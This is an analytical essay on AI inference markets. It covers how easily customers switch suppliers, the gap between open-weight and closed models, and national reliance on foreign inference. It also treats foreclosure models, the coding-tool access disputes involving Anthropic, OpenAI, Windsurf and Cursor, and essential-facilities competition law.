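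Large customers often commit to spending a set amount over a year or more in return for a discount, and a customer that leaves early may have to pay both its old supplier and its new one. But the contract also obliges the supplier to keep serving the customer, which makes an arbitrary cut-off more expensive. The usage data described here doesn't include contract terms, so the size of these effects is unknown.

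Limited capacity may be the most serious obstacle to switching if many customers have to move at once. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the frontier, came out in July 2026, its developer Moonshot AI temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone. Anthropic handled 32% of the tokens on Vercel's router in June. If it had suddenly stopped, the other suppliers would have needed to process 47% more tokens to replace it. Anthropic's customers probably couldn't all have switched at once, even though any one of them could have switched easily.

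Customers also put up with poor service. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* described frequent outages of Claude in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic still increased its lead over OpenAI in August. Its customers either found it hard to leave or thought the model was worth the interruptions, and both give a supplier some leverage.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

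How much a customer loses by moving to an open-weight model depends on how far these models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months in September 2026 for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and at six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable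 range for the tasks researchers have measured.

Long tasks may be an exception. Some developers may train their models partly on the answers of closed ones, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, of doing so on a large scale. Taboga argues that this method copies a model's answers better than its ability to recover from mistakes. If a copied model has a small chance *e* of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure over *T* steps is

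1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If the chance of an error at each step (*e*) is 0.1%, the chance of at least one error is about 5% over 50 steps and 63% over 1,000. A model that hasn't practiced recovering from errors may not get back on course, but it could still score very well on short tests. Taboga treats the accusations as unproven and leaves open how strong the argument is. Kimi K3 is some evidence against the argument, because on release it came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects.

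A customer that loses one closed model would usually move to another, and the differences between closed models are smaller than the gap to open-weight models. Epoch AI's index in May had GPT-5.5 at 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, was at 152. The margins of error are several points wide and overlap. These scores suggest that no single developer had much leverage in the spring of 2026 over a customer free to buy from the others. The gap to open-weight models becomes important if all the leading closed developers refuse the same customer, as Visa and MasterCard did with WikiLeaks. That could happen through a government order or a safety policy they all adopt.

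### Leverage by task

Most work doesn't need the best model. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in August that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art. The six models that processed most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Demirer and colleagues found that, on average, programming customers chose the most capable models and translation customers the least capable.

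Spending is more concentrated where mistakes do more damage. On Vercel's router, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, office automation and app generation. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise found that companies pay high prices for critical tasks while hobbyists move to cheap models. But businesses will pay only so much for extra capability. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* concluded that they did not think Fable 5 was worth its price, about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

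The value of a threat, L = d × T + M + W, depends heavily on the task. Suppose a bank pays $20,000 a month for a closed model to sort customers' emails. If the supplier cuts it off, the bank loses $5,000 a day for two days and spends $15,000 on moving to an open-weight model, a total of $25,000. The new model costs 87% less and sorts emails equally well, so the bank saves $17,400 a month and recovers its loss in about six weeks. The supplier therefore has almost no leverage, and its threat might even alert the bank to the savings.

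Suppose a security company earns $4 million a month by using the best closed models to find flaws in software. If one developer cuts it off and another sells an equally good model, the company might lose two weeks of income and spend $200,000 on testing, about $2.1 million in all. If every leading developer refuses to serve it, the company has to use an open-weight model that is six months behind. If a quarter of its sales then go to competitors that still have access, it loses $1 million a month for as long as it stays behind. Newer open-weight models may not close the gap, because the closed models keep improving too.

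Leverage over a particular task therefore doesn't last long. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will be able to do today's hardest work in four to seven months, and competition will soon make that work cheap. Leverage over a customer can last much longer if the customer has to keep up with competitors who always have the newest model. Security companies and software developers are more likely to be in that position than the bank with its emails.

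The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test of how easily users can switch. The model had been available for only four days but was already receiving 22 requests on Vercel's router for every 100 that went to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. It stayed offline until 1 July, yet total tokens on the router still grew 29% in June. This is weak evidence that switching is easy, because customers had hardly had time to become dependent on Fable 5 and could still use Opus 4.8.

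### Countries that depend on foreign inference

A country, unlike most companies, risks having all its users cut off at once by a foreign government. The American order of June 2026 made that risk concrete for other governments. They have three main ways to reduce it, and can combine them.

| Strategy | What it protects against | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centre running a foreign closed model | Broken connections, and foreign hosts that serve their own country first in a shortage | Permission to use the model; chips |
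| Domestic data centre running open-weight models | A foreign developer or government withdrawing the model | New versions of the model; chips |
| National model, trained at home | Foreign developers no longer publishing their weights | Usually chips |

The United Arab Emirates has pursued domestic data centres, and in May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a large cluster in Abu Dhabi. Such a cluster gives a country computing capacity within its borders and may keep some sensitive data there. But an American order to withdraw a closed model would still apply in Abu Dhabi.

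Running open-weight models on domestic machines removes that risk, but these models are some months behind the frontier, and the country would rely on foreign developers, many of them Chinese, for new versions. If those developers stopped publishing, the country could keep using the models it had. It would fall behind slowly, with time to train or buy another model.

A national model reduces a country's reliance on foreign publishers. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, and South Korea chose five teams that year to build national models. Matching older frontier models takes much less computation than building the newest ones. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-5, and it scored almost as well on Epoch's index five months later. A country with a modest budget could plausibly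 train a useful model for public services, but it would have more trouble supplying the security company in the example, which needs the newest capabilities.

All three strategies usually rely on imported chips. The Swiss universities trained Apertus on a supercomputer in Lugano that uses Nvidia chips. Installed chips would keep working after a ban on further sales, but the country couldn't add computing capacity and would have difficulty replacing chips that failed. If a foreign company operates the data centre, that company's government may also be able to order it to stop running the site.

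Running inference domestically on imported chips gives a country time to find other suppliers if chip sales stop, and how much time depends largely on software. Suppose a country has exactly enough chips when sales stop, demand doubles every year, and 5% of the chips fail every year. After two years it has about 90% of its chips and four times the demand, so it can serve less than a quarter of requests. If better software also doubles the output of each chip every year, it can still serve about 90%.

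## When a supplier competes with its own customers

Anthropic sells inference to Cursor, a tool for writing code with help from AI models, and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI has a similar product called Codex, and Google has Jules. When a programmer leaves Cursor for Claude Code, Anthropic loses some of what Cursor pays it but gains a direct customer. A supplier in this position may profit when its customers do badly. Economists call it foreclosure when a company shuts out or weakens competitors by controlling something they need.

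### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a company can hurt its competitors. In predatory pricing, a large company sells at a loss until its rivals give up, then raises its prices. It loses money faster than its smaller rivals do, and the later profits may never arrive. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they quickly sell less, and it can increase its own price or sales at once, even if every rival stays in business. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) adds that a company doesn't always need conventional market power to do this.

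Raising rivals' costs is profitable if it increases the price at which the company can sell its usual output by more than it increases the company's own average cost. Suppose one company supplies 60% of a market and small rivals supply the rest. Suppose also that a 1% price rise cuts total demand by 1% and leads the rivals to supply 2% more. If the rivals' costs rise by $1 a unit and the large company keeps its output unchanged, the market price rises by about 44 cents. The large company gains if raising its rivals' costs adds less than that to its own cost per unit. An inference supplier can put a rival's requests further back in the queue at almost no direct cost.

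A supplier that makes it harder for a customer to compete with it may also sell less to that customer. Salop and Scheffman discuss the same trade-off in a price squeeze, where a company charges its rivals more for an input, giving up some profit on the input to earn more on its finished product. They concede that a squeeze is pointless for a monopolist whose customers all need a fixed amount of the input per unit of output, because it can already collect the whole profit through the input's price. They think few industries work that way. Inference doesn't, since there are several suppliers and an application can use fewer tokens or a cheaper model.

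Suppose a supplier earns $25 a month from each user of its own coding tool and $10 from each user of a rival tool that runs on its model. It slows the rival's requests slightly, and 1,000 users leave the rival. If 600 of them move to the supplier's tool, the supplier gains $15,000 a month and loses $10,000 in API revenue. If only 300 move and the rest choose tools that run on another company's model, it gains $7,500 and still loses $10,000. The supplier breaks even when 40% of the departing users switch to its tool.

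The rival could also change supplier. If it still has 20,000 users, the supplier would lose $200,000 a month, so a 2.5% chance of losing the rival cancels the $5,000 profit in the favourable case. The chance is probably higher for an application that can redirect its requests in a few days. Poor service therefore makes most sense against customers who can't easily leave and whose users would mostly choose the supplier's own product.

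### Cognitive infrastructure

Besanson and Celani, in their February 2026 paper, tried to define when inference gives a supplier this kind of power. They call a service "cognitive infrastructure" if it meets three conditions:

- Costly substitution: other products rely on the service, and moving them elsewhere would take substantial re-engineering and testing, or would make them measurably worse, more expensive or less compliant with regulations.
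- A competing owner: the company that controls the service, or one of a few that do, also sells products that compete with its customers'.
- Means of discrimination: that company can raise its rivals' costs or lower their quality without changing its prices, for example through speed, features, access to new versions, or the choice of which tools its model uses.

The definition doesn't require the service to be indispensable. Besanson and Celani propose duties of equal treatment only for suppliers with this kind of power. They cite economic work suggesting that a controller may prefer to keep its rivals "living but not thriving", because their products attract users to its platform. A definition that required a complete shut-out wouldn't cover this behavior.

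The condition on substitution is loose, however. Any insurer or bank with a serious application has to re-test it after changing models, so most business customers could claim to meet the condition. It can't separate harmful dependence from ordinary inconvenience without a threshold for re-engineering, which the definition doesn't give.

### A model of the service gap

In April 2026 Besanson published a formal model of the argument, in a solo paper with the same main title. One supplier, U, sells inference to several rival applications and also runs an application of its own. Each user picks one application or none. The quality that users notice in application *i* is

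Q<sub>i</sub> = αq<sub>i</sub> + (1 − α)e<sub>i</sub>

The supplier chooses q<sub>i</sub>, the quality of the inference the application receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer's work on the application is e<sub>i</sub>. The weight α is the share of the application's quality that comes from inference. Besanson sets it by judgement at about 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing.

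Users weigh quality against price. If application *i* costs P<sub>i</sub>, its share of users is

s<sub>i</sub> = exp(Q<sub>i</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>) / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(Q<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>))

where exp is the exponential function, the sum covers all the applications, and the 1 stands for people who use none of them. Economists call this logit demand. Write s<sub>U</sub> for the share of the supplier's application and s for the share of each rival, assuming the rivals are alike. A small improvement in the supplier's application then raises its share by s<sub>U</sub>(1 − s<sub>U</sub>) per unit of quality. A small deterioration in one rival raises the supplier's share by s<sub>U</sub>s per unit, because that rival's users spread themselves over everything else.

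Leaving out the cost of the supplier's own work on its application, its profit is

m·s<sub>U</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> pρ − (γ/2)(q<sub>U</sub>² + Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>²)

Here m is the supplier's margin on its own application, the price minus the running cost. Each rival that buys access pays p, and ρ is the probability that a given rival buys. The last term is the cost of providing good service, and γ determines how steeply that cost rises. Better service makes rivals more likely to buy, and the elasticity η is the percentage by which ρ rises when q<sub>i</sub> rises by 1%.

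The supplier improves the service to its own application until the extra margin equals the extra cost:

αm·s<sub>U</sub>(1 − s<sub>U</sub>) = γq<sub>U</sub>

Improving the service to a rival brings in extra API revenue of pρη/q<sub>i</sub>. It also costs more to provide and takes users from the supplier's application. The supplier stops where

pρη/q<sub>i</sub> = γq<sub>i</sub> + αm·s<sub>U</sub>s

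Solving each equation for quality and subtracting gives the gap between the two:

Δq = q<sub>U</sub> − q<sub>i</sub> = (1/γ){αm·s<sub>U</sub>[(1 − s<sub>U</sub>) + s] − pρη/q<sub>i</sub>}

The first part of the bracket is what the supplier gains by winning users, and the second is the API revenue it gives up. The right-hand side still contains q<sub>i</sub>, so q<sub>i</sub> has to be calculated from the previous equation first.

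For example, let α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The supplier's application has 30% of users, ten active rivals have 3.5% each, and the remaining 35% of people use none of them.

| API price (p) | Elasticity (η) | Supplier's own quality | Rivals' quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.672 | 0.596 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.672 | 0.483 | 0.189 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.371 | 0.301 |
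| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.672 | 0.758 | none |

Cutting the API price by a third more than doubles the gap, because each rival is then worth less as a customer. The gap depends even more on how rivals respond. The elasticity covers rivals that close, move to another supplier or send part of their requests elsewhere, and Besanson treats 0.2 to 0.8 as its plausible range. At 0.2, the supplier gives rivals little more than half the quality it gives itself. At 0.8, the equations imply that it would serve rivals better than itself, but Besanson adds a cost to discourage that, so the result is best read as equal service.

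The model leaves out two things that would restrain a real supplier. Each rival in the model pays a fixed sum p however much inference it uses, but real suppliers charge by the token, so they lose revenue with every user who leaves a rival. The model also has only one supplier, and Besanson leaves competition among several to later work.

### The calibration

Besanson applies the model to four companies and reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, the largest of the four, and 0.20 for OpenAI. The inputs for Google are α = 0.8 and m = 0.4, and those for every company are p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and γ = 1. Besanson invites readers to reproduce the results by putting these numbers into the formula, but the formula doesn't give the reported gaps.

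With γ = 1, the quality Google gives its own application is 0.32 × s<sub>U</sub>(1 − s<sub>U</sub>), which is at most 0.08 because s<sub>U</sub>(1 − s<sub>U</sub>) never exceeds 0.25. The quality it gives rivals is about 0.19, close to the square root of pρη, so Google would want to serve its rivals better than itself. Even if rivals received no service, the gap in Google's favor could not exceed 0.08, less than a third of the reported figure. With OpenAI's inputs, α = 0.75 and m = 0.5, the quality it gives its own application is at most 0.094, so a gap of 0.20 is impossible there too.

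Different inputs could produce 0.27. One way is to lower γ to about 0.09 and assume that Google has half of all users. Another is to give Google about 57% of users and take the margin from the model's own pricing equation, m = 1/(1 − s<sub>U</sub>), which is never less than 1. But the paper states γ = 1 and m = 0.4, and gives no user share for any of the companies. It scores each company on how widely it sells its own applications and on its customers' switching costs, but the formula uses neither score.

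With user shares held fixed, the gap still grows whenever the importance of inference (α) or the supplier's margin (m) rises, and still shrinks whenever the API price (p) or the elasticity (η) rises. Whether there is a gap at all depends on γ, which nobody has measured. In the first row of the example, doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 removes the gap.

Neither the figures for individual companies nor their ranking is reliable. If Google and OpenAI had equal user shares, the stated inputs would give OpenAI the stronger incentive, since α times m is 0.375 for OpenAI and 0.32 for Google.

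The paper's estimate that discrimination costs $66 billion a year should be discarded too. Besanson takes the reported gaps as given and multiplies the number of users by a loss per user chosen by judgement, such as $18 a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Some of the multiplication is also wrong. Five billion Google users losing the stated $12 each would lose $60 billion, but the paper's table has $45 billion. Besanson calls the figures illustrative and gives a plausible range of $35 billion to $95 billion, but even the bottom of that range assumes discrimination that no one has observed.

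### Open early, closed late

A supplier could also treat rivals well until they depend on it. Besanson and Celani call this pattern "open early / closed late" and refer to a speech by Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission. In Besanson's two-period version, the supplier first gives rivals the same quality as its own application, which persuades them to build on its model. It later lowers the quality until rivals would do equally well by staying or by leaving and paying the switching cost.

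Suppose a rival would make $10 million a year with full service or $9 million with another supplier, and moving would cost it $3 million. If the rival looks only one year ahead, the supplier can degrade the service until the rival makes $6 million. A rival that looks three years ahead would leave if its profit fell below $8 million a year, because it can spread the cost of moving over those years. If the rival had prepared so that moving cost only $0.2 million, the supplier could not push the rival's yearly profit much below $9 million in either case. Some developers will foresee the squeeze and never build the product, and no measurement of service quality would record that loss.

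The closest thing to a real example of foreclosure is weak. In early 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse shortly before Anthropic released its successor, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a chip shortage, a change in the tasks users sent, or drift in the tests could each have caused the same complaints. A decline would also count as foreclosure only if it affected outside tools more than Claude Code.

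### Cut-offs of coding tools

In the documented restrictions on rival coding tools, suppliers openly refused access. In June 2025 the startup Windsurf reported that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf had less than a week's notice. It had also received no direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, although The American Bazaar wrote that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin seemed to have it.

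Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude after news reports said that OpenAI was buying the company for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the purchase as the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and that Cognition, the maker of Devin, took over the rest.

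Competition with Claude Code doesn't explain this decision well. Anthropic had launched Claude Code in February 2025, but it kept supplying Cursor and Copilot, which were also competitors. Windsurf was different because a rival model developer seemed about to buy it.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor also began with a change of owner. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. SpaceX was already training a model jointly with Cursor, and according to Fortune (2026) it wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex and others. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

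OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Its reasons were that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed.

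A customer that develops its own models can train them on the supplier's answers, so selling it inference can help create a stronger competitor. This concern differs from the one in Besanson's model, since even a supplier with no application of its own to protect might refuse such a customer.

Losing OpenAI's existing models seemed unlikely to hurt Cursor much. Its co-founder Michael Truell said they handled about 5% of its traffic, and Musk said he didn't care, according to 鲍's *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*. Within hours, Anthropic said it planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Cursor competes directly with Anthropic's Claude Code, but Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, from which it rents computing power.

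OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the 12 November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by the two teams. The threat may have helped OpenAI win those protections, but OpenAI also stood to gain from a deal because many programmers who might pay for Astra already use the tool.

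IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the August decision as using model access to compete and strengthening Codex. The immediate benefit to Codex would have been small, because only 5% of Cursor's traffic was at stake. Withholding Astra could have mattered more, because programming customers tend to choose the most capable models. Eleven weeks' notice gave Cursor plenty of time to redirect its requests, but even with more time it could not have found an equivalent of a model that only OpenAI sold.

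In both disputes, programmers could get round the restriction for at least some models by buying an API key from the supplier, entering it in the tool and paying the supplier's standard prices directly. This workaround makes a cut-off cheaper for the supplier, which keeps part of the revenue and gains a direct relationship with the programmer. It also limits the damage to the tool, though a tool that charges one price for everything becomes less convenient.

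European rules on switching cloud services give customers in this position little protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that the rules help customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

A tool can also lose users to its supplier without being cut off. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Cursor's price rises were driving large companies to Claude Code. Other companies avoided both by using open-source coding software, which cut some bills by as much as 97%. A supplier could cause such a move through a price squeeze, charging rivals a lot for tokens while selling its own tool cheaply. But Cursor's customers could also have left because they were using more tokens and found the bills too high. Determining which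 happened would require knowing the supplier's costs and the prices it charges large customers.

### Measuring preferential service

No one appears to have systematically measured whether suppliers serve their own applications better than their customers'. Besanson wrote in April 2026 that public data contained no such measurement and that no public evidence showed Anthropic favouring Claude Code over outside tools. That lack of evidence is little reason to conclude that Anthropic treats them equally, because outsiders haven't run the tests that would detect a difference.

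Besanson describes a workable test. An auditor sends identical requests through the supplier's own application and through its API, at the same time of day and from the same region, and repeats this for months. The auditor must compare customers with similar contracts and usage limits, and separate temporary shortages from lasting differences. Besanson and Celani would flag a difference of more than 15% that persists over any seven days, either in the delay of the slowest requests or in the share refused. For example, if 95% of requests in the supplier's own application finished within 4 seconds, the test would flag an API that took more than 4.6 seconds to finish the same share.

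A flagged difference can arise without the supplier degrading its service to rivals. Its own application may be faster or better because it runs in the same data centre as the model, reuses stored results or adds hidden instructions. Chip shortages make motives harder to judge. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers a cloud company that takes computing power away from competitors and gives it to its own AI division, whose model barely improves. The company can say it was trying to compete. Slawson suggests looking for a supplier that keeps using computing power on a model whose performance has stopped improving, when it could have sold that power at a good profit. Regulators could check this only if the company published its results or handed them over.

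Steering is also hard to detect. A model that chooses tools for a user can send more work to its owner's products, and most users won't notice. In Besanson's model, this bias grows as the owner's margin rises and as the bias becomes harder to observe. Microsoft sells Windows and Office and so could steer users easily, but it added Anthropic's Claude to one of its Copilot products in September 2025. In March 2026, after Copilot's share of paying AI users had fallen from 18.8% to 11.5% in six months, it made Claude selectable in more of them. Besanson attributes Microsoft's restraint to competition and regulatory scrutiny. That is plausible, but it is hard to refute without records of which tools the models chose, because the theory can explain steering by the owner's incentive and a lack of steering by outside pressure.

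## Refusal to supply and the essential facilities doctrine

A company whose coding tool loses access to a model could ask a court or competition authority to make the supplier sell to it, but today it would probably lose. American and European law generally let companies choose their customers, and the exceptions apply only to companies with a great deal of market power. The best-known exception is the essential facilities doctrine, under which a company may have to share something that its rivals need and cannot duplicate. Courts developed the rules in disputes over bridges, power lines and telephone networks, and later applied similar ones to software.

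### American cases

An association of railway companies had acquired two bridges and a ferry company at St Louis, which gave it every railway crossing of the Mississippi there. The US government wanted the Supreme Court to break up the association, but in 1912 the Court instead ordered it to open its facilities to other railways on fair terms. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) explains that the Court left the railways to negotiate those terms and used the threat of a break-up to make them reach a fair agreement.

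Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own distribution networks, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power to them over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the company had broken the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation, by using its control of transmission to shut out competition for local customers.

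MCI was a young telephone company whose long-distance services needed a connection to AT&T's local networks, which AT&T refused to provide. MCI sued in 1974. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled for it on this point and set out four things that a claimant must show:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility;
- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist denies the competitor its use;
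- the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI could not reasonably have laid its own wires to millions of homes, and regulators would not have let it try.

The next important case involved two companies that ran ski resorts at Aspen, Colorado. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) describes how they sold a joint six-day pass for years until they argued over dividing the money and the larger one withdrew. It then refused to sell lift passes to the smaller one even at the full retail price. The smaller company's share of Aspen's skiing fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales apparently to hurt a rival. The Court said it did not need to consider the essential facilities doctrine.

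In 2004 the Court narrowed the law in *Trinko*. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor sued, claiming that Verizon had filled its rivals' orders badly. Regulators had already penalised Verizon for this. The Court rejected the antitrust claim because Verizon had never chosen to sell this kind of access, so it had not abandoned a profitable business as the Aspen company had. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine. It also saw little benefit in applying antitrust law where a regulator could already order access. According to Hovenkamp, most federal appeals courts have since required proof that makes it nearly impossible for claimants to win.

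Windsurf and Cursor, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI moved to cut off, had both been buying access, so their position was closer to *Aspen* than to *Trinko*. But programmers could still buy at least some of the models at standard prices and use them inside the tools, whereas the Aspen company would not sell to its rival at any price.

### European cases

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. In the 1980s the Irish publisher Magill wanted to sell a weekly television guide covering every channel, but the broadcasters each sold a guide to their own programmes and refused to license their listings. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the broadcasters in 1995. The court found that the listings were indispensable for making such a guide and that the refusal had no justification. It also found that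 the refusal kept the whole market for weekly guides in the broadcasters' hands and blocked a new product that viewers wanted.

The court took a stricter line in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with less than 4% of national circulation and wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery service, the only one that covered the whole country. The court held that access had to be indispensable, and newspapers could also reach readers through shops, kiosks and the post. Bronner would have had to show that a second delivery service would be unviable even at the rival's scale, not just at his own smaller circulation.

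IMS Health sold data on medicine sales in Germany, using a map of 1,860 areas that drug companies had come to rely on. IMS held the copyright on the map and refused to license it to a competitor. In 2004 the court held that such a refusal is an abuse only if it prevents a new product for which there is potential demand, has no justification and eliminates all competition in the secondary market.

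*Microsoft* (2007) loosened these conditions. Microsoft had withheld technical information that competing server software needed to work smoothly with Windows. The EU's lower court said it was enough that the refusal risked eliminating effective competition, even if some rivals survived. It also accepted harm to technical development in place of proof that the refusal had blocked a specific new product.

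The Court of Justice loosened the law further in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel X had asked Google to make its app for electric-car charging work there, and Google had refused. The court held that such a refusal can be unlawful even if access is not indispensable, when a dominant company has developed the platform for others to use and not solely for its own business. Access need only make the app more attractive to consumers, provided the refusal can harm competition. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to make the app work within a reasonable time, and could charge for it.

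A frontier API is meant for outsiders to build on, so the Android Auto rule seems to fit it better than *Bronner* does. But every request to a model uses scarce chips, while making an app compatible with a car's screen is mostly one-time work. A court might therefore treat inference as an ordinary product and apply the stricter *Bronner* test. Under either test, the supplier would have to be dominant.

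### Defining the market for inference

Whether a supplier is dominant depends on which products count as substitutes for its own. Competition authorities often imagine that one company owned a whole group of products and raised their price by 5%. If so many customers would leave that the rise lost money, the group is too narrow, and the authority adds the products to which they would move. The largest share of sales that the imaginary owner can afford to lose is

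x / (x + m)

where x is the price rise and m is the profit margin, both as fractions of the original price. Suppose closed frontier models earn a margin of 60%. A 5% rise would then pay if they lost less than 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%, of their sales.

A bank sorting emails could easily switch to an open-weight model, but a company looking for software flaws mostly could not. A competition authority might therefore define a separate market for work that needs the newest models. It would have to show that sellers can charge customers who do this work more than they charge customers like the bank. A seller with one public price per token can't easily do this, but it could negotiate individual contracts or offer its best model only to selected customers.

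If the market covered all model APIs, Anthropic's share in 2025 would have been about 40%, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. American courts usually require a share well above half to find monopoly power. EU courts presume dominance from about 50% and have occasionally found it near 40% when other evidence supported it. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, thinks any conclusion about dominance may be premature in such a young market. He adds that an authority should consider a supplier's access to data and its ability to lower the quality of its service, as well as its market share.

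### The MCI test applied to a frontier API

A coding tool that sued a frontier developer for cutting it off would fail to show that a monopolist controls the facility, because several developers' best models scored about equally well on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. The tool could argue for a narrower market. On Vercel's router, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, which would be strong evidence of monopoly power in an American court if the router were the whole market. But most customers buy elsewhere, and a high share proves little if they can switch in a few days.

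The coding tool probably couldn't train a frontier model itself, but the test is whether it has a reasonable alternative. It can buy from another closed developer or use open-weight models that are some months behind, though the open-weight models might be too weak for customers who insist on the newest model. *Bronner* would still be a problem for its claim in Europe, because several companies have built frontier models, which shows that duplication is viable for a company with enough money.

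Denial is much easier to prove, since Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their decisions. It becomes harder to prove if the developer still sells the same model through a cloud company or directly to the tool's users. A supplier can also keep selling but on terms that no competitor could accept, which lawyers call a constructive refusal. Zapata Sevilla points out that the EU's court does not require proof of indispensability in that situation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals cannot break the law by squeezing them on price. Poor service raises the same difficulty and is also hard to measure.

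Supplying one more API customer is technically simple, but the appeals court that decided *MCI* later held that the feasibility requirement covers every legitimate business reason for refusing, as Guggenberger notes. A developer short of chips could rely on *Hecht* (1977), a dispute over whether a second football team could use Washington's main stadium. The appeals court said an owner need not share if sharing would be impractical or would stop it serving its own customers adequately. The developer could also argue that the customer might use the model's answers to train a competing model, as OpenAI feared with Cursor, or that the customer is dangerous. A court would ask whether the developer applied the same reasons to customers that didn't compete with it.

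The claim would be much stronger if one developer had a capability no one else could match. For example, one model might be the only one that can reliably find a certain class of serious software flaws, with competitors two years behind. Its developer might sell access to every security company, then launch its own security product and cut those companies off while it still has spare chips. All four elements of the *MCI* test would be present. The earlier sales would help satisfy *Trinko*, especially if the developer refused the security companies even at its public price.

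If a model leads its competitors by only a few months, a customer that sued for access would probably have an equally good alternative long before the court decided. MCI waited nearly nine years for the appeal ruling in its case against AT&T. Only a quick temporary court order could protect the customer in the meantime.

### Several suppliers refusing one customer

If the leading developers all refused to supply the same customer, their legal position would depend on whether they had agreed to do so. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it can apply even if no member of the group is a monopolist. If each developer refused for its own reasons, the customer would have no claim under the *MCI* test, although the effect on the customer would be the same. The St Louis railways couldn't argue that they had acted independently because they owned the crossings together.

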